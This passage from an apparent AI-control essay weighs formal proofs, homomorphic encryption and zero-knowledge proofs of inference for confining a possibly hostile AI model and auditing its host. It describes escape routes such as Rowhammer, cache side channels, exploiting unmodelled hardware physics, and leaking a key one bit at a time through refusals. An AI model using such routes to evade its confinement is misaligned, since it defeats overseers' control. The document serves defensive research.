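| Part of the theorem | What it assumes | What would violate it |
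|---|---|---|
| Operations from *O* | The list is complete | A Rowhammer bit flip, or an interposer that drops writes |
| What the adversary observes | *obs* leaves nothing out | Timing, power use, repeated ciphertexts on the memory bus |
| The enclave's successive states | The processor executes every instruction as specified | Malicious microcode or a hardware Trojan |
| The same measurement | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | A weak hash, like the one AMD used for microcode patches |
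| The same outputs | The enclave's own program doesn't give the secret away | A hostile model |

The theorem covers attacks from other enclaves, so if its assumptions hold, a hostile model in one enclave can't steal the attestation key from the enclave that signs quotes, but the same protection also applies to the hostile model.

Proving confinement requires a theorem that protects everything outside the model from the model, rather than the reverse. It must show that, whatever the model does, it can affect the outside only through permitted outputs. Researchers have proved isolation of this general kind for programs running on the seL4 microkernel, so such a proof is realistic. It would not show whether the permitted outputs cause harm.

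Even a fully verified monitor depends on some trusted hardware. *Sanctorum* (Asanović, Song and Devadas, 2018) lists a random-number generator, a private key created during secure startup, and a mechanism that isolates memory. A factory that altered the random-number generator could make the key guessable, and the proof would still be valid.

### What the models left out

Komodo's proof, published in October 2017, assumed a correct processor and excluded side channels. Less than three months later, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that exploits speculative execution in processors to leak data through side channels.

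Formal models of processors had generally described a machine that executes one instruction after another, without speculation. The proofs were correct, but they showed secrecy only against an attacker who sees *obs*. The actual attacker could also see timing, which can reveal secrets that *obs* alone does not. Researchers have since built models that include speculation and proved programs safe in them, but they could do this only after someone had discovered what was missing.

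Rowhammer exposed a gap in *O* instead. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the underlying hardware. They propose extending the proofs to the hardware itself, starting with simple chips, sensors and memory devices that each have a physics-based proof.

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), Jon Bird and Paul Layzell describe running into unmodelled physics by accident. They let an evolutionary algorithm rewire transistors on a circuit board and keep the arrangements that came closest to producing a steady oscillation. Some of the successful circuits used the board's tracks as an antenna and amplified radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating their own oscillation. A simulation of only the listed components would have missed this solution.

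The algorithm had no information about radio, so exploiting unmodelled physics doesn't take great intelligence. But it could rewire the hardware, and it received a score after every attempt. An AI model in a virtual machine can't rewire the hardware and receives no such score. It controls only which instructions run, which was enough for Rowhammer but gives it much less to experiment with. The radio is good evidence that designers' models of hardware leave things out, but weaker evidence that a confined AI could find and use them.

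*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is revised. This danger seems remote for a server, because the attacks on enclaves so far have used effects that physicists understood well but that were missing from a specification.

### Dickson's critique and the replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can describe the world in symbols precisely enough to get strong guarantees about it. Its best example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of internal bugs, but this didn't rule out a defective transistor or guarantee a safe landing. Even perfect software would remove only about 20% of the risk in Mars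 missions, according to one analysis the paper cites.

Dickson also doubts that anyone could model the harm from a synthetic virus or a misleading chatbot. A commenter objected that he was attacking a more ambitious claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make, since their examples include narrower goals, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. This objection is especially strong for enclaves, because "no other program can read this memory" is much easier to specify than "this molecule is harmless".

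Nora Ammann, another of the framework's co-authors, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model must be correct but need not be exact. For example, it can leave the exact temperature unspecified if it correctly states that the temperature stays below 50 degrees. Engineers call this a sound overapproximation.

Cryptographers already do something similar for leaks. They assume that the attacker sees each memory address the program touches and each branch it takes, then write code in which neither depends on the secret. This prevents ordinary cache and branch-predictor leaks, including ones nobody has discovered, although leaks through speculative execution or power use require further assumptions. The method is practical for a small program that signs attestation quotes. Physical faults are harder to cover this way, because if the attacker can change any bit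 at any time, almost nothing useful can be proved.

A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thinks useful overapproximations aren't feasible. The critic adds that runtime monitoring, which Ammann also recommends, would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The second point seems unfair, because a proof shows that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold, and a monitor can check for signs that they no longer do.

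Dickson's most relevant question for attestation is how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. He concludes that people would have to keep inspecting the hardware. Ammann suggests binding the proof to the machine with cryptographic authentication, which is itself a form of attestation, and accepts that this requires untampered hardware. A proof can strengthen an attested system, but it can't show that the physical chip matches the design, which is the evidence attestation lacks.

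Ammann also says the approach is meant only for AI systems that aren't capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles. Tegmark and Omohundro list hardware with proofs of tamper detection as an open research problem. They want a proof that a device detects every physically possible attack, perhaps with sensors for temperature, radiation and electric fields, and erases its keys in response. An attacker could then destroy the keys by triggering the sensors, so even a perfect version would trade availability for secrecy.

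For the hardened server, the most promising thing to verify may be the chip that caps outgoing data. Its specification is short: in any period of *t* seconds, the chip lets out at most *Rt* bits plus a fixed allowance for one packet, where *R* is the cap. The proof wouldn't need to describe the language model, because the limit has to hold for every possible input. The chip could use a simple processor without speculative execution, and the model couldn't run code on it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, broadly supports this sort of work in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, but doesn't think verified software can replace work on AI safety.

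### Running a model under encryption

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the machine that runs the model. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer without the key.

A toy scheme for single bits, simplified from a 2010 design by van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues, shows how this can work. The key is a secret odd number *p*. To encrypt a bit *m*, choose a large random number *q* and a small random number *r*, and compute

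*c* = *pq* + 2*r* + *m*

The remainder when *c* is divided by *p* reveals the bit. It is odd if *m* is 1 and even if *m* is 0. For example, if *p* is 101, then with *q* = 5 and *r* = 3, the bit 1 becomes 505 + 6 + 1 = 512. With *q* = 7 and *r* = 2, the bit 0 becomes 707 + 4 + 0 = 711. Anyone can add these to get 1,223, which leaves a remainder of 11. Because 11 is odd, the sum decrypts to 1, which matches 1 + 0. Their product is 364,032, which leaves 28. Because 28 is even, the product decrypts to 0, which matches 1 × 0. Addition and multiplication of bits are enough to build any computation of a fixed size.

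The remainders grow during the computation, and each multiplication roughly doubles their number of digits. Once a remainder exceeds *p*, decryption gives the wrong answer. In 2009 Craig Gentry showed how to shrink the remainders by running the decryption procedure under encryption. This makes computations of any length possible, but it is one of the main reasons they are slow.

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Paul Christiano proposed that the technique could also confine a hostile program. He supposed that researchers had an automatic test for whether an AI was safe. The hostile AI and the test would both run under encryption, and the only output would be a message from an AI that had passed. Nobody has such a test, but a proof checker could serve the same purpose for a narrower task, such as producing a program that meets a specification.

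Computing on encrypted data confines a model more strongly than anything a chip maker sells. The computer performs the same additions and multiplications in the same order, whatever the encrypted values are. If the weights are encrypted too, the model can't influence which addresses the computer reads or how long the computation takes. It therefore can't hammer a row of memory, signal through the cache or call the TDX module. Someone who opens the server and records all its memory traffic gets only ciphertext.

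All this depends on a mathematical problem being hard, and nobody has proved that it is. In the toy scheme, an attacker who could recover *p* from a collection of ciphertexts could read everything. Practical schemes depend on other problems, which nobody has solved despite years of attempts. The scheme would have to withstand an AI system that was very good at mathematics, so "however capable" needs a qualification here as well.

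Computing time is a more immediate obstacle. In *THOR*, Moon, Yoo and colleagues (2024) ran the 110-million-parameter language model BERT on 128 encrypted tokens in about ten minutes on one GPU. The same GPU would normally need a few milliseconds, so encryption made the work roughly 100,000 times slower. A terabyte of 16-bit weights holds 500 billion parameters, about 4,500 times as many as BERT. If the time grew in proportion, one pass through such a model would take a month. A method a thousand times as fast would still need 45 minutes. The THOR test also encrypted only the text. Encrypting the weights too, which the box requires, would take longer.

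### Proofs of inference

Encryption doesn't ensure that the host runs the right computation. In the toy scheme, for example, anyone can flip an encrypted bit by adding 1 to it. A zero-knowledge proof of inference addresses this problem. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. Whoever runs the model then attaches a proof that the answer came from those weights and that prompt.

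The prover translates the model's arithmetic into equations between polynomials, and the verifier tests them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so if the verifier picks from *N* possible points, a false equation passes with probability at most *d*/*N*. With *d* around a trillion (2⁴⁰) and *N* around 2²⁵⁵, this bound is about 2⁻²¹⁵, which is negligible. The prover's commitment to the polynomials relies on additional cryptographic assumptions.

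Such a proof can replace an attestation quote as evidence of which model produced an answer. A stolen attestation key, an interposer or a Trojan in the server wouldn't help an attacker fake the proof. The randomness used to choose the model's words must also be fixed in advance, or the operator could rerun the model until it gave a convenient answer.

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports generating a proof of one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. An ordinary pass takes well under a second, so proving it took on the order of a thousand times as long, or more. Newer systems are probably faster, but proving every answer from a large model would still take a lot of computation.

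An auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample of answers, provided the operator has to commit to each answer before learning which ones the auditor will choose. If proving an answer takes about 1,000 times as much computation as producing it, proving one in 1,000 would roughly double the total computation. An operator who secretly used a different model for 3,000 answers would be caught with probability 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, but a single harmful answer would have only a 0.1% chance of being checked.

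It also doesn't help against a hostile model running as approved. The prover needs the weights in readable form, so a cloud company that runs the prover can copy them unless something else prevents it.

### The keyholder and the reader

The table compares how each method affects the eight assumptions behind a valid quote, supposing the cryptography were practical to use on a large model.

| Assumption | Verified monitor and firmware | Model runs under encryption | Proof of inference |
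|---|---|---|---|
| The system's behaviour follows from the measured code | Out of reach | The model can act only through decrypted answers | Shows which weights answered, not whether the answer is safe |
| The workload can't reach the TCB through its interfaces | Removes mistakes that break the specification | Removed | Out of reach |
| The attestation key doesn't leak | Rules out the leaks in the model of the machine | No longer needed for secrecy; a decryption key takes its place | No longer needed to identify the weights |
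| Firmware is authentic and current | Fewer patches, but operators still have to install the right version | No longer needed for secrecy | No longer needed for a correct answer |
| The verifier and its reference values are right | Can cover the verifier's code, not the choice of values | Somebody still has to choose what to run | The commitment becomes the reference value |
| Signers and keyholders are honest | Out of reach | Moved to whoever holds the decryption key | Moved to whoever approves the commitment |
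| Nobody tampers physically | Assumed | Removed for the server, not for the machine that decrypts | Removed for the server, not for the machine that checks |
| The chip is as designed | Assumed | The same | The same |

Encryption removes more rows than proof does, but only by moving trust to another computer. The machine that decrypts the answers needs trustworthy hardware, sound software and physical protection, but it can be small and stay in the developer's own building, and the model never runs on it. Several people could hold shares of its key. If users send their own prompts, the holders of a single key can read those too, so private inference needs a more complicated arrangement.

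The decrypted answer then goes to a person. Encryption would contain a hostile AI, but it would not make the AI's advice safe to follow. Christiano's follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, imagines such an AI as a genie, far more intelligent than all human scientists combined, that can speak only through a filter its owner controls.

Ammann proposes accepting only answers that come with a proof of being both correct and unique, such as the prime factors of a number listed in increasing order. The model can only give the one right answer or decline, so each reply can leak at most one bit. To leak a random 256-bit key, the model would need at least 256 questions and would refuse about half of them, often enough that someone should notice.

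Few tasks have one provably right answer. A commenter on Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work has such an answer, and how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Ammann concedes in the post that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. A developer who wants a model to write essays, give advice or explain its code therefore has to allow text that no formal proof covers.
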